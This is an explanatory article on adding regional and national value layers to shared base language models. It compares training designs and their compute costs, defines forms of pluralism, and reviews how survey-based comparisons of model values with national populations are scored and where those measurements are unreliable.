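# Regional and national values in language models: shared base models and local fine-tuning

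## What does it mean to put regional and national layers on a shared base model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People in most countries now use such models to write letters, study and ask for advice. Much of that advice involves values, or judgements about what matters and what people owe one another, such as how strictly to raise a child or who should look after an ageing parent. The usual answers differ from country to country, but most models are built on a small number of base models, which companies trained mainly in the United States and China. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

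Governments and researchers who want a model to reflect local values need to know whether every culture must train its own model from scratch, or whether developers can add a regional layer and then a national one to a few shared bases. A layer here means a stage of training, or a small add-on, applied to a shared base. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, favours sharing. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* quotes him describing one open system that "understands all the value systems – at least at the basic level", which anybody could then adapt to serve a particular population. Whether this can work depends on the stage of training at which a model acquires its values.

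### The stages of training

Suppose a user writes that her 78-year-old mother can no longer live alone. The user works in another city and asks what to do. One adviser would start from a daughter's duty to take her mother in, while another would start from the mother's independence and look for professional care.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and settings for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient guide to the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the larger model, which has 32 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and similar sources. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed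 more likely. According to *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), if many writers in the corpus answer a question, this objective pushes the model to give each answer about as often as they did. A corpus full of American advice columns makes "look at assisted living" a likely reply to the daughter, while a corpus of family forums from a country where three generations share a house favours "bring her home". Developers also choose what goes into the corpus, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), notes that developers' values can enter through the filters used to select good text.

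The Olmo team then continued training on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics and code, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents. They deliberately mixed examples of instructions and worked reasoning into this material. A base model is therefore less distinct from an assistant than the definition suggests, and a country that adopts a released base also adopts those examples. A local developer can also resume training at this point on new text, such as a national-language corpus, which is called continued pretraining. It affects how the model answers the daughter's question in the same way as pretraining does, but with far less text.

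Post-training comes next and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. If the writers of those examples open every reply about family with "ask her what she wants", the model learns both the phrase and a priority for individual choice. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of answers in which one is marked "better". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. Annotators who grew up living with a grandmother may well mark "bring her home" as better. According to Ziems and colleagues, annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that a model learns,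 although the clients and managers who instruct the annotators often decide which values take priority.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Much of this work in Olmo 3 uses tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. The Olmo team also extended the method to general chat, where a program can't check an answer such as advice about a mother. The reward there has to rest on some judgement of quality, which can again reflect a view about family duty.

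An adapter is a cheaper way to carry out the later stages, not an additional stage. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the developer freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains only a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with *W + BA*. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a correction of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1%. A provider can keep one base and swap adapters by country. Finally, cultural prompting instructs the model to answer as a person from a named country would. It changes no weights and lasts only as long as the conversation.

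### Four designs and their costs

Pretraining takes far more computing than post-training. Training the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for pretraining in the broad sense and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million at market rates. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measure computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The shared base of the larger model took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including one round of SFT common to all variants. The rest of the post-training for the ordinary assistant took 7,128, or about 1/157 of the base. The reasoning variant, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps, took 96,561.

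The cheapest design is a single global model that users or local providers steer by prompt. It depends on the model already containing every country's values in a form that a sentence of instruction can bring out. When nobody has written that sentence, the model's owner decides what the user hears. The nearest existing products are what Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) classes as massively multilingual models. These cover a hundred languages or more and come mostly from large US firms. Tech Brew (2025), summarising that work, says they suffer from the "curse of multilinguality", meaning that they perform less well in any one language and lack its cultural context.

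LeCun instead proposes a single base model with national fine-tunes. This assumes that pretraining teaches the model about many ways of life, and that the choice among them happens in post-training, which a country can redo for itself. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched *Project Tapestry* on this plan in April 2026, with LeCun as its chief science adviser. Participants would train a common base together, and each would then apply its own fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO to a copy, so that its choices would not enter the shared base.

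An early result counts against a simple version of this plan. In September 2026, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* team announced that continued pretraining on culturally grounded data had changed a model's answers to values surveys without significantly changing its behaviour in open-ended use. The daughter might therefore get the same advice as before, even if the model now answers "strongly agree" to a survey question about duty to parents. The finding is self-reported and comes from a first proof of concept, but it is easier to believe because the team had good reason to hope for the opposite.

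A few regional bases, each with national fine-tunes, would sit between the global model and the fully national one. The linguistic case for this is fairly good. A researcher interviewed by Stanford University (2025) explains that models improve faster when they can share information across related languages, which have words, phrasing and structure in common. Stanford HAI describes regional models for 10 to 20 languages, built by academics, governments and nonprofits in the Global South, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) finds region-wide models in Southeast Asia alongside others for single national languages. But the design also assumes that neighbours have similar values, and related grammar is no evidence of that. In practice, a developer may also make the "regional base" by continued pretraining of a global one, which costs less than training from scratch and keeps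 whatever the model learned from the global corpus.

Building a separate model for each country makes most sense if pretraining fixes values so firmly that no later layer can replace them, or if a government wants control of the technology for other reasons. One obstacle is that a small language may not have enough text. The AI Alliance, which is promoting its own alternative, also lists compute, funding and specialised staff as obstacles. For scale, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* reports a government grant of ₹988 crore ($112 million) to one Indian consortium for a range of models from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights.

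Multiplying the GPU-hours from Morrison and colleagues gives a rough comparison for a group of 20 countries. This assumes that training each base model takes as many GPU-hours as the larger Olmo 3, and that training each layer takes as many as that model's ordinary assistant.

| Design | Bases | Post-training layers | GPU-hours, final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model, steered by prompts | 1 | 1 | 1.13 million |
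| One base with national fine-tunes | 1 | 20 | 1.26 million |
| Four regional bases with national fine-tunes | 4 | 20 | 4.63 million |
| A separate model per country | 20 | 20 | 22.56 million |

These costs cover final runs only. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and comparisons consumed 82% of all computing in the project, and more than 91% in each post-training stage. A country that had to repeat all the experimentation would pay at least ten times as much for its layer, which is still well below the cost of a base model. The figures also exclude pay for the people who write examples and compare answers, which may well be the larger expense for a national layer. Steering one model with prompts and giving each country its own fine-tune therefore differ little in computing cost. A more expensive design is justified only if these cheaper ones fail to produce the intended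 values.

### Values, fluency, knowledge and etiquette

Fluency, cultural knowledge and etiquette are easily mistaken for local values. A model can write faultless Vietnamese to the daughter, describe how families in her province usually divide the care of parents, and use the right forms of address for her and her mother. The value is how much weight its advice gives to the mother's claim against the daughter's career, and a model with all three skills may still weigh these as a newspaper columnist in Chicago would.

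A model's score on one quality is weak evidence about its other qualities. *Goldfish* (2024) trained separate small models for 350 languages and found that they beat much larger multilingual models at predicting text and at grammar. This result concerns fluency and is not evidence about values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which compares six Indian and six global models, tests values and practices separately. It follows the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who pictured culture as an onion with values at the core and visible practices in the outer skins. Some of the Indian models are fine-tunes of global ones, so the comparison is directly relevant to what a local layer adds.

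### Three meanings of "approximating a region's values"

Even with values isolated, the aim remains ambiguous, because people in one country disagree. A survey might find that 60% of respondents think children should take in an ageing parent, 30% think family and state should share the care, and 10% prefer professional care. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three targets for a model meant to approximate such a country, which they call forms of pluralism.

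Overton pluralism takes its name from the political term for the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. For a question *x*, the window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers the whole of *W(x)*. Such a model would tell the daughter about all three arrangements. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice can make fringe views look as credible as the others.

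Under steerable pluralism, a model should answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a requested attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value. If the daughter asks for advice that puts her mother's independence first, the model should give it. Requests for broad attributes can lead to stereotyped answers, and a developer must decide which attributes the model should refuse to reflect.

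A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do. In symbols, *P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*<sub>population</sub>(*y* | *x*) for every answer *y*. In the example, the model would give the three answers about 60, 30 and 10 times in a hundred. Researchers who compare models with national surveys are usually testing for this kind of pluralism, and they have several scores for the size of the gap. A model that matches a population also reproduces its harmful opinions, in proportion to how common they are. For many open-ended questions, nobody has recorded how often people give each answer.

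A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A model that always explains all three arrangements, but picks "take her in" every time it must choose one, passes the Overton test. It fails the distributional test because it gives that answer 100% of the time, while only 60% of people chose it. A model that picks in the proportions 60, 30 and 10 passes the distributional test but fails the Overton test, because each user sees only one view. If it also ignores requests to put independence first, it fails on steering as well. A third model may follow every such request and still recommend professional care, the choice of one person in ten, whenever the user names no standpoint. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

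Anyone who claims that a model represents a region's values must also say whose answers count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a grid that crosses the three objectives with three kinds of human reference: a whole population, countries and regions, and subgroups such as age or religious groups. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 stated both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to be included. For countries and regions, the grid has ten entries for distributional pluralism, seven for steerable pluralism and none for Overton pluralism. Under their selection rules, no work had shown whether a model can lay out the range of views within a particular country, which may be the most useful thing it could do for someone in the daughter's position.

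The choice of reference matters especially for regional layers, because a regional average can hide differences between countries. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the combined figure of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the groups are two countries in one region, a regional score would show no error. The weights matter too, because a regional target is a weighted sum of national ones. If countries are weighted by population, one very large country can count for more than all its neighbours combined. Equal weights avoid this, but then the result depends on how the region's people are divided into countries.

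## How are a model's values compared with a country's?

In most comparisons, researchers give a model survey questions that thousands of people have already answered, then measure how far its answers are from those of each country. The questions usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which academics repeat every few years in many countries. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), the survey's seventh wave has 259 questions, and interviewers collected the answers between 2017 and 2021. Researchers mainly score the answers in two ways. One reduces ten answers to a point on a map that places countries by their values. The other compares the share of people who chose each option in a question with the probability the model gives that option.

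### Placing a model on the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built their cultural map from ten survey items on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's aims and the qualities children should learn at home. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for placing a language model on this map, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) largely follows it.

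They began with the human data, 393,536 responses from the WVS and the related European Values Study. The items use different scales, so the team standardised each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sums of the ten items that capture the most variation between respondents. The team kept two of these sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled them to match the published map:

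*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A high *x* indicates self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity, and a low *x* indicates survival values, which put economic and physical security first. A high *y* indicates secular values, and a low *y* indicates traditional values, which give more weight to religion, family and authority. Each country's point is the average of its respondents' positions. The map has 107 countries and territories.

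The team then instructed the model to answer the survey as "an average human being" and to give only a score or option for each question, such as a number from 1 to 10 for how justifiable abortion is. They standardised these answers with the human averages and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human data and rescaled the result as before. Because wording might affect the answers, they used ten versions of the instruction, with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the ten resulting points.

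The last step is to measure the straight-line distance between the model *m* and a country *c*:

*d* = √((*x*<sub>m</sub> − *x*<sub>c</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>m</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>)²)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. To test cultural prompting, the team added a country of birth and residence to the instruction and remeasured the distance to that country.

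The map is easy to read, but its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the human answers, so two models can be at the same point and still disagree about God or abortion. National averages also hide disagreement within a country. If half of a country rates abortion 1 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that answers 5 would look close to that country even though nobody there agrees with it.

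### Comparing answer distributions

Comparing whole distributions avoids that mistake. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. They then computed the similarity of the two distributions and averaged it over all questions.

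Their measure of similarity uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, let *M* be the distribution halfway between them, so that *M*<sub>i</sub> = (*P*<sub>i</sub> + *Q*<sub>i</sub>)/2 for each answer *i*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*<sub>i</sub> log₂(*P*<sub>i</sub>/*M*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *Q*<sub>i</sub> log₂(*Q*<sub>i</sub>/*M*<sub>i</sub>)

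The distance *d* is the square root of this divergence, and the similarity is Sim = 1 − *d*. Similarity ranges from 0, for distributions with no answer in common, to 1, for identical distributions.

*Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question from the dataset, on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The published shares add up to 96% for India and 95% for the United States, so the calculation first rescales each set to 100%. The model in the last row is invented for illustration.

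| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, published | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| India, rescaled | 10.4% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| United States, published | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| United States, rescaled | 33.7% | 16.8% | 49.5% |
| Halfway distribution *M* | 22.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Invented model | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The sum for India is 0.233 and the sum for the United States is 0.255. Their average is a divergence of 0.244, which gives a distance of 0.494 and a similarity of about 0.51. With natural logarithms, the same data would give a similarity of 0.59, so raw similarities from two papers are comparable only if both used the same logarithm base.

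By the same calculation, the invented model has a similarity of 0.54 to India and 0.96 to the United States. Agarwal and colleagues subtract one from the other to get the Cultural Alignment Differential (CAD):

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US) = 0.54 − 0.96 = −0.42

A negative value means that the model is closer to American answers. But −0.42 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the two countries are. The normalised score therefore divides by the distance between them:

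nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US)) = −0.42 / 0.494 = −0.85

The invented model's lean towards the United States is 85% of the largest possible lean. Normalising matters when a researcher averages over many questions, because the largest possible lean varies between questions. If two countries have a similarity of 0.6 on a question, a CAD of 0.1 is a quarter of the possible lean, but if their similarity is 0.1, the same CAD is only a ninth.

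The normalised score always stays between −1 and 1 because the Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the model to the United States by way of India can't be shorter than going directly:

*d*(model, US) ≤ *d*(model, India) + *d*(India, US)

CAD equals *d*(model, US) − *d*(model, India), so by the triangle inequality it can't be greater than *d*(India, US) or less than −*d*(India, US). These limits depend on the square root in the distance, because the divergence alone doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For example, if the model always answers yes to a yes-or-no question, Indians split evenly and Americans always answer no, a normalised score that used divergences would be 2.2, above the limit of 1.

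Both scores can mislead. A score of zero means that the model is equally far from both countries, but it may be far from both. Agarwal and colleagues found several models that resembled neither country as closely as the countries resembled each other, which shows up only in the raw similarities. Dividing by the distance between the countries also magnifies noise when that distance is small. They limited the noise by using 94 questions on which the two countries had a similarity of at most 0.6, so they never divided by less than 0.4.

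Normalising can even change whether a model appears to favour one country. Three Indian models in the study looked neutral on CAD but leaned towards the United States on nCAD. Normalising gives extra weight to the questions on which the two countries are closer, so the American lean must have been stronger on those questions. This seems to conflict with the paper's explanation that these models side with Americans whenever the two cultures disagree. A developer should therefore check which questions produce a score before trying to correct it.

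### Answer order and wording

Both procedures assume that a model's answers are fairly steady. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They changed the format of the questions but not the meaning, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

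Researchers usually correct for order bias by permuting the answer options. Agarwal and colleagues presented every order of the answers, up to 24 per question, and averaged the results. This stops a preference for the first option from counting as a preference for its content, but it can also hide the bias, because a model that always picks the first option will end up with an even distribution over all the answers, much like a divided public. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the larger base models of that period often gave nearly even distributions whatever the question, so their spread was not evidence of a range of views.

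A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question, which permutation can't fix. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. They changed only the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "thoughts" instead of its "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. The models' positions on the compass shifted by more than the distance between the quiz's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

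These models are now several generations old, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might be steadier. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models on the ten map items, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model and item they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

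Here σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation of the answers when a researcher repeats one prompt, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation over 30 rewordings, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is the spread of average answers between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences the test is supposed to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

That percentage partly reflects how the researchers defined the ratio. They added the two kinds of noise, which gives the largest reasonable total. Combining them as independent errors would produce fewer failures. The signal also depends on which models are in the study. Adding several models with similar answers would lower σ<sub>culture</sub> and raise the ratio, even if no model had become less steady.

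Their result for the map doesn't depend on the ratio. A friendly or combative tone in the instruction moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but moved one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba by only 0.11. For comparison, GPT-4o's average distance from a country was 2.42 on Tao and colleagues' map, though the two studies fitted their maps differently, so the units are only roughly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fairly low median ratio, but its rating of homosexuality differed from its first answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale.

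The natural way to handle a model's sensitivity to wording is to use many prompts, repeat each one and report the spread. In the map part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues collected 100 answers per item, ten for each of ten instructions. This method shows how much a model's answers vary, but not which wording is right. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting chosen by the researcher that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature zero a model gives almost the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, and at higher settings the same model looks more divided.

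Nguyen and Ahmad also recommend dropping every item with a ratio above 1. For the median model, this removes four of the ten items. But the map's weights apply to all ten, so a researcher who drops four has to refit the map or give up the coordinates.

### Forced choice and refusal

A survey needs an answer to every question, but many models won't give one. Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four options of the compass test, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without insisting on a choice. The share of valid replies ranged from 0% to 75.8% across the models. Of the 100 invalid replies they read, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were plain refusals. Setting out both sides is close to what Overton pluralism requires, but in a forced-choice test it either counts as a failure or leads to more pressure until the model picks a side. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave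 models this test forced a choice.

The answer options given to a model can affect whether it appears to favor some countries. In a disputed finding, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they gave the same model similar comparisons on a four-point scale with no middle option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. The model may have learned that neutrality is the safe answer to such questions, so this doesn't prove that it is impartial. But the ranking alone was weak evidence of how the model would treat people when it wasn't forced to choose.

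*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice, conceding that fixed options lose nuance but arguing that they make large comparisons consistent and manageable. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different tests. The critics' data partly support this. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested with reworded prompts stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout. In the neutral tone, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was in the self-expression half of the map. Within this format, the general direction of a model's answers therefore seems fairly dependable, but its exact distance from a particular country does not.

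Some models refuse certain items however they are prompted. Llama 3.1 8B, from the US company Meta, declined the items on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt. AceGPT, built for Arabic speakers, refused the item on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place either model on the map. Softening the wording to avoid refusals can cause other problems. Nguyen and Ahmad had at first asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal, and this became their least reliable item. Returning to the original wording lowered its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. Models also refuse the most contested items, so leaving these out removes much of what distinguishes countries.

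### Averages, leaks and narrow questionnaires

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers on behalf of different countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale. A middling answer is never very far from any country's, so a model that answers consistently can score well on distance alone without having learned anything about national differences. The study therefore also considers how far a model's answer for a country departs from the global average.

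Comparing distributions of answers has a related problem, because two countries can differ even when people within each country disagree. Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. Their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. "American-leaning" doesn't describe this model very well, since it gave so little probability to an answer that two in five Americans chose. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with individual respondents and social groups across Europe instead of relying on national averages alone. This shows disagreement within countries, but it needs detailed background data, and many respondents hadn't stated their income or occupation.

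A model may also have seen the survey it is tested on, since the WVS questionnaires and results are public and a pretraining corpus may well contain them. The model could then reproduce a national figure from a published table without using that value in its advice. The risk is greater when developers train on survey answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) divides 21 WVS questions into training and test sets, but also gives the model a persona that includes a summary index of values. Two of the test questions, including whether men make better political leaders than women, are components of that index, so the persona reveals part of the answer. The paper discloses this overlap and notes that the test set has no economic questions. Newly written questions would prevent this kind of leak, but researchers would have to survey people in each country again to obtain the human answers.

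Results on a few topics may not carry over to others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by one of Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, then by two, and so on. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so the weakness lies partly in inferring a whole culture from a few scores. Each of the five models also answered for a different set of 13 countries, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between models. None of the ten map items is about who should care for an ageing parent, so a model's good position on the map is little reason to expect good advice on that question.

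### Free text and decisions

Values surveys ask a model for ratings, such as a score for abortion from 1 to 10, but people usually ask for advice or a draft. Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how a model handles those requests. People's answers to values surveys correlate somewhat with their behaviour, but nobody can assume the same of a language model. An early result from the AI Alliance is a reason to take the warning seriously, because new training data changed survey answers without much effect on open-ended use.

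The most direct way to address the problems with multiple-choice tests is to let models answer in free text. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts or opinion pieces on the same 62 statements. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction. This suggests that either the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement or the free-text format encouraged disagreement, but the experiment can't show which. Each model's free-text answers still took both sides on at least ten statements, depending on the prompt. The prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the answers were more constrained than in ordinary conversation.

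Open answers also need a judge to classify them. In this study, GPT-4 sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement and neither, and matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample. That was an easy task compared with judging how much weight a page of advice gives to duty and to independence. On the harder task, a judge model's ratings may reflect its own country's view of what counts as balanced.

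Researchers can test a model's values by giving it a decision to make in a scenario. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which letter they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before their rating changed the results significantly on three of the six dimensions. So did giving the model the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. A model may also prefer one letter because of its quality, so the preference isn't clear evidence of a value. A scenario is closer to real use than a questionnaire, but its result still applies only to one task and one way of asking. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, which would at least stop them from choosing the format that gives the most striking answer.

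*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) uses local texts instead of an international questionnaire. Native or near-native speakers selected 699 statements on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy from governments, civil rights groups and news agencies, covering five languages and nine national contexts. The team measured the probability that models would agree with the statements and also collected longer written responses. Models refused more often when statements were in English or in translation. An evaluation in English alone can therefore misjudge how a model treats the same issue in another language.

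CIVICS avoids much of the distortion that comes from translating an American or European questionnaire, but it can't measure how far a model's values are from those of a country's people. It has no survey answers showing how many Italians or Turks agree with each statement, and official bodies may hold views that the public doesn't share. Its coverage is also uneven. The Australian statements deal only with disability and welfare, and those on surrogacy come only from Italy, Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore. A regional project could collect its own statements in the same way, but it would still have to ask a sample of people in each country whether they agree with them.

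## Are countries in a region alike enough to share one set of values?

Surveying a new sample of people in every country is expensive. A regional layer would avoid some of that work if one set of target answers could represent several neighbouring countries. Social scientists have long studied whether countries in a region share values, and they have found that country averages fall into regional groups, though some countries are hard to place. But most of the variation in values is between people in the same country, which an average can't represent.

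### How researchers draw cultural zones

Inglehart and Welzel group countries on their cultural map by shared religious, linguistic or political history. Recent versions have eight zones: Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, the Confucian countries of East Asia, West and South Asia, and an African-Islamic zone. The map's two dimensions summarise differences between countries much better than differences between individuals. They account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten items, according to a World Values Survey description quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, but 39% of the variation between individuals in Tao and colleagues' analysis.

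The psychologist Shalom Schwartz began with the theory that every society has to settle how far individuals are independent of the group, how to get people to behave responsibly, and whether to fit in with the world or change it. He then asked schoolteachers and students how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. He used their average ratings to identify seven groups of countries: West European, English-speaking, Latin American, East European, South Asian, Confucian-influenced, and African and Middle Eastern.

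The two schemes agree on a good deal despite using different questions and respondents, which makes the shared groupings more credible. Both have English-speaking, Latin American and Confucian groups, and both group much of Africa with the Middle East. They differ most in Europe, where Inglehart and Welzel separate Protestant from Catholic countries and Schwartz has a single western group. A developer would therefore train two western European layers under Inglehart and Welzel's scheme but only one under Schwartz's.

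Some countries fit badly in either scheme. Japan belongs to the Confucian zone, but its people give more weight to self-expression than people in China do. Schwartz found Latin America fairly uniform except for Bolivia and Peru. The African and Middle Eastern grouping looks weakest. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) reports a cluster analysis of 35 African countries in which Algeria, Egypt and Morocco grouped together without Tunisia or Sudan. How similar countries are also depends on which value is measured. On the 0-to-100 scales cited in the paper, countries within Sub-Saharan Africa differ by up to 18 points on collectivism versus individualism, 30 on distrust versus trust, and 50 on duty versus joy. A single target for the region might therefore be tolerable on individualism but badly wrong on duty.

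People in different countries may also understand the same question differently. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a warning by political scientists Alemán and Woods that value scores from the WVS are not properly comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, some of the measured difference between zones reflects how people understand the questions rather than what they value, and the problem is worst in the regions where developers have the least evidence from other sources.

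### Neat averages, divided populations

A regional target replaces many people's answers with one set, so it helps to know at which level the differences arise. Statisticians split a person's answer *y* into parts:

*y* = μ + *r* + *c* + *e*

Here μ is the average over everyone, *r* is the region's departure from that average, *c* is the country's departure from its region, and *e* is the person's departure from their country. If all groups are the same size, the variances of the parts add up:

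Var(*y*) = σ²<sub>region</sub> + σ²<sub>country</sub> + σ²<sub>person</sub>

In an invented example, people in six countries rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree that children should take in an ageing parent. The three northern countries average 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0, and the three southern ones average 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0. The standard deviation within each country is 2.5.

| Level | Variance | Share of all variation | Share of variation between country averages |
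|---|---|---|---|
| Between regions | 1.00 | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Between countries in a region | 0.17 | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| Between people in a country | 6.25 | 84.3% | not counted |

Region explains almost 86% of the differences between country averages, which form two distinct clusters. A regional target would be within half a point of every country's own average. But region and country together explain less than 16% of the variation between people. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the middle northern country agrees more strongly than a random person from the middle southern one about 29% of the time.

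A regional layer can replace national ones if σ²<sub>country</sub>, the variance between countries in the region, is small. But if σ²<sub>person</sub>, the variance between people within a country, is large, any single set of answers, regional or national, will describe many of them poorly.

### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Published estimates of the share of variation explained by country range from about 1% to more than 20%, and much of the spread comes from how far researchers averaged the answers before comparing them. Estimates based on individuals' single answers are at the low end. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) quotes Hofstede's calculation that nationality explained 4.2% of the variance in his survey of one technology company's employees, and a later recalculation by Gerhart and Fang of about 2% to 4%. A single answer also contains a lot of noise, such as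 a misread question or a passing mood, which counts as variation within the country.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework. They found that 16% to 21% of the variance was between countries, depending on which of four dimensions they looked at, and 79% to 84% was within them. Their data points were averages of whole samples, such as a group of students or managers, which removed most individual disagreement, so the country share for individual people is probably lower. However, where data were thin, they merged the Arab countries into one unit, and did the same for Scandinavia, most of Africa and the former Soviet republics. Any differences between Egypt and Morocco, or Sweden and Norway, therefore count as differences within a "country", which would lower the measured country share. This merging hides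 the differences that matter most to anyone planning regional layers.

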